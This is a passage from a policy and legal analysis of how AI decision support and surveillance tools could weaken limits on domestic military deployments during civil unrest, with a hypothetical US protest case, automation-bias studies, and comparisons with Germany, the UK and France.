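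Washington ended a face recognition pilot in 2021 after police had used it to identify a protester, but Defense One (2025) points out that local bans do not apply to federalized or military forces. The article warned of what could happen and did not report that troops were using face recognition. No comparable list of software appears to have been published for Los Angeles, Portland, Chicago or Memphis.

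### The Xinjiang platform

Police in China run a far more extensive system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The Public Security Bureau in Xinjiang, a region in northwest China, developed it to find what the bureau considers security threats. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how the platform combines biometric and medical records, utility use, locations, digital communications and data on second-hand cars. Officials add reports about residents' ethnicity and religious practices, such as donating to a mosque. Some of the cameras that feed the platform have used algorithms designed to detect Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim minority that the platform targets.

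The platform then flags people for the authorities. Supposed signs of criminality have included emotions and changes in facial expression or skin pores. But investigators found that simple, fixed rules determined whom to detain, not predictions from machine learning. Crude rules can sort a whole population when enough data is held in one place, and these rules contributed to mass detention in re-education camps.

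Chinese officials justify the platform on security grounds but have not published the results of its pilot, and Sania and colleagues found little information about oversight or safeguards. The platform's documented operator is the civilian police. Sania and colleagues do not discuss the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that has answered to the top command of China's armed forces since 2018. Its troops may have helped with detentions or guarded camps, but the study contains no evidence about whether they used the platform or acted on its output.

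### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues compared the Xinjiang platform with five other systems. They followed each through ten stages, from the original idea and purchase to testing, oversight and current use, and looked for features that helped governments repress people or avoid accountability. Their evidence included audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and interviews, most of which they examined in July and August 2025.

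| System | Where | Main users | Type, according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence plate readers | United States | Police, businesses and residents' groups | Policing |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | 13 local police forces | Policing |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | City welfare department | Administrative |
| Lavender | Gaza | Israeli military | Military |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Regional police and officials | Policing |
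| Sfera | Moscow | Metro system and police | Transport |

Lavender is the only military system among the six. Israel used it to identify and recommend targets in Gaza, outside its own borders, so it provides little evidence of what armies do to people at home.

The British vans scan faces in the street to find suspects, and no soldiers take part in the version the study describes. The United Kingdom has a mix of recommendations rather than a dedicated law on face recognition, and outside auditors found that officers had wide freedom to decide when using it was proportionate.

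Moscow's Sfera began as a transport system that lets passengers pay for the metro with their faces, but the police have also used its cameras against protesters. By 2022 they had detained 141 residents whom the system had identified. Many people who had joined earlier protests reported being arrested shortly before public holidays, when no protest had begun. A 2022 Russian law on biometric data exempts security and law enforcement work.

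Sania and colleagues conclude from the case of Flock that fragmented systems can escape oversight as effectively as centralised ones that answer to a powerful executive. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens own the footage their cameras collect and can share it with police. Officers must record why they search the database, but investigators found entries too vague to audit. Informal sharing has also let federal agencies get around state laws. Because the network has so many owners, no single authority can shut it down or take responsibility for abuse, and Flock itself cannot detect when a user misuses it.

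That conclusion rests mainly on one company's product. The study covered only features that make repression easier and left those that restrain it for later research. It therefore cannot show that a democracy and an autocracy pose equal risks with similar tools. SlimmeCheck is a counterexample. Amsterdam tested it, published evidence that it wrongly flagged some groups more often, and dropped it. It is the only one of the six that officials are known to have formally dismantled.

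### Why limits on soldiers miss so much

The documented cases suggest that civilian agencies run most domestic AI surveillance, though no one has measured their share. All five systems in the study that governments or companies used on their own populations were civilian. In the United States, Flock's network alone is far larger than the few publicly known military programs. These cases are not a representative sample, because the study includes only systems with enough public documentation, and military programs are easier to keep secret. They do show that a government can build extensive surveillance without using its military.

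Years before the current deployment, Washington's city police used Dataminr and other tools to watch protest activity online. They did so between 2014 and 2021, according to records obtained by the Brennan Center and the research collective Data for Black Lives. StateScoop reports that Dataminr gave the police 40 free licences. The Guard now uses a product from the same company, and a ban on soldiers using it would not affect the police.

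Civilian agencies have their own limits, including warrant requirements, but sometimes break them. In 2020 and 2021 the Secret Service used Stingrays, phone-tracking devices first developed for the military to follow militants in Iraq and Afghanistan. Defense One notes that Homeland Security's inspector general found some of this use broke the law.

Separate rules for soldiers and civilians also work badly when the two share data. Civilian agencies had already collected the police records in Northern Command's version of Maven, so the command did not need to send soldiers to gather them.

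## How could AI decision support weaken the limits during civil unrest?

The D.C. Guard and Northern Command already use decision support software inside the United States. Nothing published so far shows that it has led a president to send in troops or led police to arrest a protester. A hypothetical case helps show how that could happen.

About 100,000 people plan to march through a large American city on a Saturday to protest immigration raids. A week earlier, a few people threw bottles at a federal building. The governor and the mayor do not want troops and say the police can manage. Fifty of the marchers intend violence, but no official knows that number.

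### Monday: a forecast of disorder

An Army headquarters runs a forecasting model on police reports, social media posts and records of past protests. The model estimates a 70 percent chance of serious violence.

The Pentagon's 1980 directive lets an ordinary unit gather information on civilians during unrest only if there is a distinct threat. An AI forecast can make this rule circular, because the unit can produce evidence of a threat by running data it already has through a model. Human analysts can also reason in circles, but a superior can ask them for their reasons. The superior may be less likely to question a model's percentage because it looks like a measurement.

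*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how the performance of AI models can drop sharply in conditions that differ from their training data, often without anyone noticing. The paper is about weapons and battlefield planning, but a model trained on other cities' protests could fail in the same way when used in a new one.

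Experience may not correct the model either. If troops arrive and the march stays calm, officials can credit the troops rather than question the prediction. Police tools that score the risk of domestic violence have a related problem. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), the data usually leave out what the police did, so a case that officers made safe looks as if it had been low-risk from the start.

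When the governor of Rhode Island asked for federal troops in 1842, President John Tyler replied that he had no power to anticipate insurrections (Croner, 2026, *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act*). Section 12406 now leaves more room for forecasts, because it covers the "danger" of a rebellion as well as an actual one. The triggers in the Insurrection Act mostly describe things already happening, such as people obstructing federal law, so a forecast alone should not satisfy them.

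### Wednesday: a finding that the police cannot cope

A president could sign a finding that civilian officers cannot protect federal staff and buildings in a city, and attach an AI forecast as evidence. Courts give such findings great deference as long as they reflect a plausible view of the facts, and the forecast would help the finding meet that test.

In the Portland case, Judge Immergut compared the president's claims with recent events and found that the September protests had generally involved no violence against federal staff or property. She left out the more violent protests earlier in the summer, the strain on federal guards from threats elsewhere, and the government's view that unrest around the country made Portland more dangerous. Executive Functions doubted that she should have excluded all of this under such a deferential test. A forecasting model could combine those factors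 into one current figure for Portland, which would make it harder for a judge to set aside the older and more distant events.

Immergut also relied on the president's exaggerated statements, such as his description of Portland as "War ravaged", to find that he had not acted in good faith. Executive Functions said it was unclear how a court would apply a good-faith test if the government had otherwise presented facts that met the legal standard. A measured forecast from staff using an AI model could help supply such facts, even if the president had made his decision before they ran the model.

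In the Portland appeal, the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that a president could call up the Guard "on no evidence whatsoever", according to Croner. A forecasting model would always give the government some evidence.

A forecast cannot remove the limits on judges' deference to the president. In the Chicago case, the Seventh Circuit held that judges owe the president no deference on what the words of a statute mean, and that "political opposition is not rebellion". A forecast that a riot is 70 percent likely does not show that a rebellion is equally likely. A judge could also ask how often the model's earlier forecasts had been right, and the government's claims would look less plausible if it refused to answer.

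The risk is greater under section 252 of the Insurrection Act, the only trigger for which even Joshua Braver accepts broad deference (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Brookings' *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois* (2026), a summary of an expert discussion for congressional staff, reports that courts might be reluctant to second-guess a president who invoked the act.

Congress once dealt with this problem through the 1792 militia law, which required a judge to make the necessary findings before the president could act, as Vladeck explains in *181. Courts and Domestic Use of the Military*. George Washington obtained those findings from Justice James Wilson before sending troops against the Whiskey Rebellion. In the hypothetical case, by contrast, the forecast comes from a headquarters that answers to the president.

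### Saturday morning: where the troops go

The president has federalized 1,500 Guard members to protect federal personnel and buildings, without invoking the Insurrection Act. The Posse Comitatus Act still applies, so the troops may not police the crowd.

During a protest, a decision support system could estimate the risk on each city block and update its map every ten minutes. If the map showed the greatest danger to immigration officers along the march route, the commander might move 200 soldiers there. Their official mission would still be protection, but they would be standing in front of a crowd and might soon be directing it. Experts at Brookings observed that the administration had already stretched the idea of protecting federal "functions" well beyond its established meaning. A map that links the danger to federal officers with the location of protesters would make it easier to stretch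 that idea further.

The software's speed makes legal problems harder to catch. A military lawyer reviewed the deployment plan on Friday night, but the software has produced about 36 new maps since dawn, and each may call for different troop movements. The lawyer can approve the system in general or examine a few of its recommendations, but can't review every change as carefully as Friday's plan.

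The armed forces want this speed for good reasons. In the war with Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The Army's staff college has also tested language models in the war games that officers use to compare plans, and *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes gains in speed, depth and rigour. An enemy missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but the organisers of a march have usually announced its route, so a commander would normally have time to wait for a lawyer before moving soldiers towards it. A standing order could require that wait before any movement towards a crowd and still let commanders use the software to speed up everything else.

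### Saturday noon: a list of names

An Army unit then uses another model to search public posts and purchased phone location data for marchers who may be planning violence. Suppose the model flags 99 percent of the people who intend violence and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Intend violence | Do not intend violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 50 | about 1,000 | about 1,050 |
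| Not flagged | about 0 | about 98,950 | about 98,950 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

Only about 5 percent of the roughly 1,050 people on the list are correctly flagged as violent. The model is 99 percent accurate in the ordinary sense, but peaceful marchers outnumber violent ones by about 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate puts far more peaceful people than violent people on the list. For half the names to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 peaceful marchers.

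Ranking the names may help, because the top 20 could be much more reliable than the whole list if the model gives its highest scores to people who posted detailed plans. But police with 1,050 names have little reason to stop at 20, and the same arithmetic would still apply to names further down the list.

Software makes the problem worse by making it easy to check everyone. A human team would probably start with people about whom it had a specific tip, because every file takes time. Kahn and colleagues cite an example from targeting, in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as an operation in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Widening a search to people who are less likely to be guilty makes the resulting list longer and less accurate. If the Army unit searched a metropolitan area of two million people for the same 50, it would wrongly flag about 20,000, and only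 about one name in 400 would be correct.

Under the rule against direct participation in law enforcement, soldiers probably may not rank named people for arrest. A military unit could try to get around this rule by describing its AI-assisted ranking as analysis and sending it to the police as information. Mirasola (2025), in *The War on Drugs and Trump's Domestic Uses of the Military*, notes that Congress passed a 1991 defence law allowing the military to support counterdrug operations with intelligence analysis, among other things. An agency that wanted a ranked list of protesters could look for a drug connection among them to try to bring the work under that law.

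### Saturday afternoon: an arrest by the police

City police load the list onto officers' phones. An officer sees a woman on the list step into a street the police have closed and arrests her for obstructing traffic, though hundreds of other marchers have stepped into the same street.

The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest. A flag that is correct one time in 20 would fall far short of that, but the officer doesn't need the flag because he saw her commit a traffic offence. Courts generally do not consider an officer's private motives if there was probable cause, so the arrest is lawful even though the Army's list determines who gets arrested.

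Military help can in this way stay formally indirect and still decide the outcome. No soldier touched the woman or gave an order to the police. Her lawyer could argue that the military's work pervaded the police operation, or that officers singled her out for her political views, since they left alone others who did the same thing. Both arguments depend on the lawyer finding out about the list, which the arrest report may not mention.

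Mistakes can also spread after the arrest. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 tasks for which police in England and Wales could use language models and 17 risks, with more than 40 examples of how those risks can affect the progress of cases.

If the woman is one of the thousand peaceful people on the list, it is hard to say who wronged her. The officer saw an offence. The analyst passed on a score and arrested nobody. The company that built the model can say it sold advice, and the commander can say the department had approved the product. A "willful" breach of the Posse Comitatus Act is even harder to prove when each person handled one part of the process. Rules for autonomous weapons would not help, even if lethal force were used, because, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out, software that advises a commander can shape a decision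 without carrying it out.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes "moral buffering", in which people follow a machine partly because it spares them some of the guilt if things go wrong. It also raises a longer-term worry that soldiers who hand over difficult judgements will lose the ability to make them. Requiring one named officer to sign and answer for each list would at least make it harder to pass the blame around.

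### How readily people follow bad advice

This would matter less if officers and commanders were sceptical of the software's output. Experiments on automation bias have had mixed results, which seem to depend heavily on whether people can check the advice themselves.

In the most relevant military study, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong. The comparison group was 702 university-educated young people from a nine-country survey that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022.

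The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the public. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public when they counted only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often, in about 44 to 45 percent of all trials, although Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

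These results are encouraging for the military, but cadets are not experienced commanders, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools had become much more familiar. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the testing was good, but official approval can also increase trust in a bad system. Kahn and colleagues add that even without automation bias, standing procedures could instruct soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies.

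Dobos and colleagues found even less deference. In 2024 they showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 short video clips each and asked them to decide whether to shoot an approaching person. Some clips had labels like those AI software might add, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. This may be partly because the researchers had warned the cadets that the labels could be inaccurate.

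In both studies, participants could look at the aircraft or the person and judge. An officer who receives a riot forecast or a stranger's threat score has nothing comparable to look at. Experiments with chatbots may therefore be a better guide, even though most of the people in them were not soldiers.

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and let them consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to get some questions right and others wrong. In the first of three experiments, people who opened the chat followed its wrong advice about 80 percent of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People answered about 46 percent of the questions correctly without help, 71 percent when the chatbot was right and 31 percent when it was wrong. Access to the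 chatbot also made them more confident. Shaw and Nave call this reliance on the chatbot "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) defines as accepting an AI's answers uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment, which deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Access to the model cut people's accuracy from 27 to 9 percent, and the share willing to admit they did not know from 44 to 3 percent. Paying people for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16 percent. The fall in admitted ignorance is particularly worrying for the finding on Wednesday, since the honest answer may be "we don't know whether the police can cope".

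Expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice, but not reliably. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), advice from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When physicians started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, they resisted its advice 92 percent of the time if they found no support for it in the model's citations, but only 35 percent of the time if they did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. Even so, a threat briefing that cites real police reports could be more persuasive than a threat score alone without being more accurate.

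*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* cites research in which practitioners were more likely to follow an AI's advice when it matched their own view. A commander who already expected a riot would then accept a forecast of one, while a commander who expected calm might ignore it, so the software would confirm commanders' assumptions more often than it corrected them.

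These differences would greatly affect how many peaceful people stay on the list of 1,050 names. Suppose human reviewers keep all the correct names but also approve some of the wrong ones. If they accept 8.3 percent of the wrong names, as the cadets did with the aircraft, about 80 peaceful people stay on the list and 37 percent of the remaining names are correct. If they accept 80 percent, as the chatbot users did, about 800 peaceful people stay on it and 6 percent of the remaining names are correct. The tasks are too different for this to be a prediction, but it shows that human review can improve the list a lot or hardly at all.

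A commander may also get advice from AI outside any approved system. Small Wars Journal's *AI is Not a Replacement for Your Staff. Or Your Therapist* (2026) quotes Major General Hank Taylor, then the top US Army officer in Korea, as saying "Chat and I are really close lately". He had used a chatbot for personal decisions and encouraged his subordinates to do the same.

### How the same software could support the limits

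Software can keep a better record of a decision than people usually do. A system could save the data behind Monday's forecast, the model version and every map the commander saw on Saturday. A judge could then check whether the president's finding matched the forecast, and the arrested woman's lawyer could find out how her name got on the list. But this benefit depends on rules that require the military to keep the records and show them to a court. The experts at Brookings said there is currently very little oversight of domestic deployments.

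A forecast can also count against a deployment. If the model had given a 5 percent chance of violence, the president would have had to explain why he sent troops anyway. Officials might respond by running several models and keeping only the most alarming result, so a court would need to see all the results.

The system could warn a commander that a proposed movement would amount to crowd control, or block requests to rank individuals for the police. These safeguards would help soldiers who want to obey the law but are tired, rushed or new to the job. They would help less when the bad instruction comes from superiors, as it did in Los Angeles, because superiors could change the software's settings as quickly as they announced the "constitutional exception" there.

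Better information may also prevent violence. A commander who can see that a crowd is running from a fire is less likely to think it is attacking. Brooks thinks that AI and surveillance may reduce police use of force, even though they create new threats to civil liberties. Rejecting a system's correct output can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the output and shot the plane down, killing 290 people.

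These are good arguments for using software to describe what is happening, such as where the crowd is or which exits are blocked, but much weaker ones for using it to predict what named people will do. Descriptions are easier to check on the spot, and a mistake about a blocked exit does not put anyone on a list.

### Is the military the wrong institution to watch?

Brooks would object that this case puts too much emphasis on soldiers. Her main example of newer coercion is Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which put thousands of federal employees on leave within weeks, with help from AI tools. It also froze or cancelled billions of dollars in spending, partly on the basis of a rapid AI review of programmes. Universities and charities lost money they needed to pay staff. Even the Department of Defense complied, "all without a shot fired". Brooks warns that access to tax and benefit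 records could let a government put pressure on private individuals as well.

The invented case partly supports her, because only the deployment on Saturday morning strictly requires the military. The Department of Homeland Security could produce the forecast, the FBI could compile the list, and the police already make the arrest. If civilian agencies did all three, the list would be just as inaccurate and the Posse Comitatus Act would not apply.

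Brooks's main example, control over payments, is less convincing as a guide to civil unrest. It works best against people and institutions that depend on the government for money. It can frighten some people out of marching, but it can't clear a street of 100,000 people. For that, a government needs people who are prepared to use force, and the president can send soldiers into a city over the objections of the mayor and governor, who control most of the police. A mistake by armed troops facing a crowd can also kill people within seconds, whereas a court can order the government to restore a salary. Brooks accepts that the older military threats still "loom large".

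Her argument affects how lawmakers should write new rules, though it does not justify relaxing the rules for soldiers. A ban on ranking protesters for arrest, for example, would need to cover whichever agency runs the model. The Privacy Act similarly restricts records of protest activity at every federal agency, but it does not bind the city police who arrested the woman.

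## How do other democracies limit their armed forces at home?

US law mainly restricts soldiers from taking a direct part in law enforcement, and much of what decision support software does would not count as direct participation. Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Mexico share the American worry about soldiers acting as police but deal with it differently. Some of their rules apply only when troops use or threaten force, while others also apply when troops watch people from a distance or when any public authority processes people's records by computer.

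### Germany's ban on deployment

Germany has the strictest rule of the five. Article 87a of its constitution, the Basic Law, has since 1968 let the government deploy the armed forces (the Bundeswehr) for purposes other than defence only where the Basic Law expressly allows it. The Federal Constitutional Court interprets this rule strictly to stop governments from claiming unwritten powers, so an argument like the one for the American president's protective power would probably fail in Germany.

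The main peacetime exception is Article 35, on disasters. One of Germany's 16 states can ask for troops after a natural disaster or an "especially grave accident". If the disaster threatens more than one state, the federal cabinet can send them. The whole cabinet must decide, even when time is short. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down a rule that let the defence minister make urgent decisions alone in these larger emergencies (*Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse*, 2013).

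A 2005 law allowed the air force to shoot down a passenger plane that terrorists meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) struck down that power because killing innocent passengers would violate their right to life and human dignity. It also held that Article 35 did not allow troops on disaster missions to use any specifically military weapons.

Six years later, both of the court's panels sat together and abandoned the second point. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) now allows military weapons, but only as a last resort in a disaster of catastrophic scale. WSWS (2012), a socialist news site, called this a "spectacular turnaround", and one judge, Reinhard Gaier, dissented, arguing that the court was in effect amending the constitution. The court also held that the danger from a crowd of demonstrators does not count as an especially grave accident, so a government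 cannot use Article 35 to send armed troops against a protest.

### The Tornado over the protest camp

These rulings concerned weapons. The leading German case on military observation arose from the June 2007 summit of the G8, a group of large industrial countries, at Heiligendamm on the Baltic coast. Opponents of the summit set up a camp for up to 5,000 people at nearby Reddelich. The state government had asked the Bundeswehr to photograph the area from the air and look for buried stores and damage to important roads. After riots in Rostock on 2 June, the state government and the Bundeswehr agreed on another flight. On 5 June, the day before the summit, a Tornado fighter jet flew over the camp at about 114 metres, below the normal minimum of about 150 metres, because of bad weather. Bundeswehr staff selected 19 pictures and sent them to the police.

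The Green group in parliament complained to the Constitutional Court, which rejected the complaint in 2010 without deciding whether the operation was lawful, according to WSWS (2010). A woman who had stayed at the camp also sued the state government. After she lost twice, Germany's highest administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, ruled partly in her favour in *Faktischer Eingriff in die Versammlungsfreiheit durch Tiefflug eines Tornado-Kampfflugzeugs über Demonstranten-Camp* (2017).

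The court held that the flight had interfered with her freedom of assembly. The jet was deafening, frightening to look at and unexpected, and an ordinary person in the camp could have taken it as a message from the state to stay away from the protests. The photography did not add to this effect, because it was not clear that anyone on the ground could have noticed the cameras.

But the court also held that the flight was not a "deployment", so the ban in Article 87a did not apply. The military is deployed when the state uses military personnel or equipment as an instrument of power to interfere with people's rights. Using the military's ability to threaten or intimidate is enough, even without force. Purely technical help for another authority is not a deployment, and Article 35 allows it even when there is no disaster. The jet was helping the police find out whether there was a danger, which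 the court classed as technical help.

This distinction is hard to follow because the court said that whether the military had been deployed must be judged objectively, but it had also accepted that an objective observer would have found the jet intimidating. The result matters for AI because forecasting and sorting usually take place before anyone has identified a specific danger. An army unit that analysed images for the police at that stage could also say that it was only providing technical help.

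Other parts of the ruling are more protective. The judges had to accept a lower court's finding that nobody could identify the woman from the pictures, even with technical aids. A 2007 Bundestag research paper quotes the government saying much the same about pictures in which people were visible. If the flight had deliberately collected personal data, the police would have needed evidence that people at the protests posed a serious danger. Cameras good enough for face recognition could therefore have changed the outcome.

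The woman could also sue without proving that the state had a file on her. It was enough that she had been in the camp and that the flight might have affected a protected activity. The American activists in *Laird v. Tatum* failed to establish their right to sue. The German court did not extend its reasoning to the later analysis of the pictures, which she could not have noticed and which did not identify her.

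The court also decided who was responsible for the flight. The state government argued that it had not chosen the altitude, but the court held that an authority that asks for help remains responsible for what the helper does, unless the helper clearly goes beyond the request. Under that rule, police who asked the army for a list of suspects could not easily blame the army for its mistakes. The court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the flight had been proportionate.

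### Germany's limits on automated analysis

Germany's strongest protection against software comes from privacy law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) concerned two state laws that let police connect separate databases and search them for links between people, places and events. Police in Hesse used their system thousands of times a year, while Hamburg had not yet used its powers.

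The court found both provisions unconstitutional. Germans have a right to "informational self-determination", which means a say over how the state uses their personal data. Automated analysis interferes with this right for everyone whose data goes into it, even if the police obtained all the data lawfully. It can interfere again if combining old records produces new knowledge about a person. American agencies generally take the opposite view of searches in data they already hold.

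The court did not ban such systems, but it required stronger reasons for using more intrusive ones. It judged intrusiveness by the kind and amount of data, the method of analysis, the risk of error and discrimination, and how hard it is to trace how the software reached its results. Police may use the most intrusive methods only when there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. A system may need much less justification if it finds only what police could have found more slowly by hand, or if it only identifies dangerous places without producing information about people.

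In the hypothetical American march, the map of dangerous blocks might pass the easier test if the software produced it without generating personal information, but the list of 1,050 names would face the strict one. The judges worried that automated analysis could make suspects of innocent people. They assessed what the laws permitted, including self-learning AI, even though the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist.

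Hamburg's provision became void immediately. The court let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest, but only for particularly serious crimes and with a written explanation each time. The judgment concerns the police, but fundamental rights bind every public authority in Germany, including the Bundeswehr. A military unit doing the same analysis would therefore presumably need a statute with similar limits, even if its work counted as technical help under the Tornado ruling.

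### Germany's new drone law

Germany has recently loosened its rules on using troops at home so that they can deal with drones. The Federal Criminal Police Office recorded more than 1,000 suspicious drone flights in 2025, according to a motion by the Grüne Bundestagsfraktion (2026), the Green group in parliament. Before the change, the Bundeswehr could help police against drones but could not use weapons to stop them.

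The German government's bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2025) allows troops to use weapons or other means against a drone to prevent an especially grave accident. It also speeds up the response to a single state's request for troops by letting defence ministry officials decide in the minister's place, without having to consult the interior ministry. The lower house passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026 (Bundestag, *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2026), with the governing parties and the far-right AfD voting for it (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026). The upper house approved it on 6 March (Stemmler, *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, 2026).

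Shooting down a drone avoids the problem that decided the 2006 case, because nobody is on board. It is harder to settle what counts as defence, which needs no special permission under Article 87a. The Bundeswehr's *Rechtslage Inland* (2026) counts repelling any military threat, at home or abroad, as part of defending the country. But Reuters notes that the pilots are often untraceable, so officials may have to guess whether a drone belongs to a foreign military. The new law also requires federal police to send the Bundeswehr information about drones whenever there are factual signs of a case of defence, so a broad definition of defence would give the military more data as well as more power.

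A failed drone attack on Leipzig airport in August 2026 increased the pressure for further change. Daniel Günther, the premier of Schleswig-Holstein, suggested that Germany might need to amend the Basic Law, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Günther* (2026). An expert quoted by Volmer (2026), in *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?*, said police could not cope with fibre-optic-guided drones, which radio jamming cannot stop. But Groh (2026) argues in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung* that the present division of work between police and soldiers is adequate if they train together, and that Germany needs neither an amendment nor a wider definition of defence.

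Groh's position is more convincing on law than on equipment. The 2026 law already lets soldiers bring their own technology when the police lack it. A different proposal, described in Table.Media's *Danger from drones* (2025), would let soldiers check the identity of suspicious people outside military areas, which is much closer to ordinary policing than shooting at an aircraft.

### The United Kingdom and Northern Ireland

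The United Kingdom has no general ban on using soldiers at home. Under a system called military aid to the civil authorities, a police force or other public body asks for help through its own government department, and a defence minister decides without needing a vote in Parliament. Official policy treats troops as a last resort, for when the civil authority lacks the people or skills and cannot get them elsewhere in time. A local commander can act without a minister's approval if lives are in immediate danger.

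In the United Kingdom, the legal basis for using soldiers at home comes from old common law duties to help keep the peace, the government's inherited executive powers, and a few statutes. Soldiers who are called out gain no police powers, but like anyone else, they may use reasonable force to prevent a crime. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, nearly 1,000 soldiers took over guard duties so that armed police could patrol elsewhere.

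Ordinary courts can try soldiers for what they do on such missions. In 1995 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that Private Lee Clegg had no special defence as a soldier after he shot a teenager in a stolen car in Belfast. Another court later quashed his murder conviction because of new evidence, but the rule remained.

Northern Ireland shows how much a deployment can change under this system. The government sent troops there in August 1969 because the police were exhausted after days of rioting between Protestants and Catholics. Many Catholics welcomed them at first. The operation lasted until 2007, and soldiers killed about 300 people. On Bloody Sunday, 30 January 1972, paratroopers sent to make arrests shot dead 13 people at a civil rights march in Derry, and a fourteenth died later. The first official inquiry largely cleared the soldiers. A second reported only in 2010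 and found that none of those shot had posed a threat that justified shooting them. British soldiers had also made matters worse in Boston in 1770, when troops sent to suppress resistance to taxes killed five colonists, as Angeloni and Tremitiere recount.

In February 1972 a Belfast court ruled that Northern Ireland's parliament had never had the power to authorise soldiers to break up gatherings. Within hours, the parliament in London passed an act that made the soldiers' past actions lawful. Judges could review the military's powers, but they could not stop a government with a majority from authorising the military's actions retroactively.

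The Army also collected a lot of information. Soldiers and police searched about 75,000 houses in 1973 alone, and the Army put vehicle records on a computer. In 1982 soldiers arrested a Belfast woman, Margaret Murray, at her home, recorded her personal details and photographed her without her knowledge. She sued and lost, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the Army's actions in 1994. By then the police had been in charge of security for more than a decade, partly because the government had concluded that relying on soldiers made the conflict look like a war.

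British rules on observation came much later than those on force. In 1979 an English judge held that the police could tap a phone because no law prohibited it. Parliament has since replaced that approach with surveillance statutes. The main statute on covert surveillance, passed in 2000, covers the armed forces as well as the police and sets conditions for secretly watching people in a way likely to reveal private information. Under official guidance, repeatedly checking one person's public posts may require authorisation, while a general look at what people are saying usually does not. AI complicates this distinction because a general look can produce a list of individuals. Data protection law exempts the military from many duties when defence requires it.

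A special court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, hears complaints about surveillance, including surveillance by the armed forces. People can bring a case without proving that anyone watched them, and the tribunal can examine secret evidence. This removes the obstacle that stopped the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, although people still have to suspect they were watched before they will complain.

### France's written orders

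In France, the armed forces may act at home to support civilian security only if a civil authority formally requisitions them. The authority is usually a prefect, the central government's representative in a region or department. The requisition is a written order that states the task, and the military decides how to carry it out. The principle dates from the French Revolution. Under current policy, the authorities may turn to soldiers only when civilian means are non-existent, insufficient, unsuitable or unavailable.

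The gendarmerie, whose members are soldiers trained as police, makes this separation easier to maintain. In 1891 soldiers fired on a May Day crowd at Fourmies and killed nine people. Thirty years later, France created mobile units of gendarmes to control crowds so that ordinary soldiers would not have to. A 2009 law placed the gendarmes, who have full police powers, under the interior ministry and dropped the requirement for a written requisition when they maintain public order. French law therefore limits ordinary soldiers much more tightly than it limits gendarmes.

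Operation Sentinelle has tested that separation since January 2015, when the government put about 10,000 soldiers on the streets after terrorist attacks in Paris. Sentinelle patrols guard stations, places of worship and other possible targets. They may hold someone caught committing a crime until the police arrive, but they cannot check identities. In March 2019 the government used them to guard buildings during the "yellow vest" protests, which freed police to deal with the crowds. Ministers insisted that the soldiers would not control demonstrators. The military governor of Paris then said that soldiers could open fire if lives were threatened. His statement alarmed many people, although soldiers and police had been under the same firearms rules since 2017.

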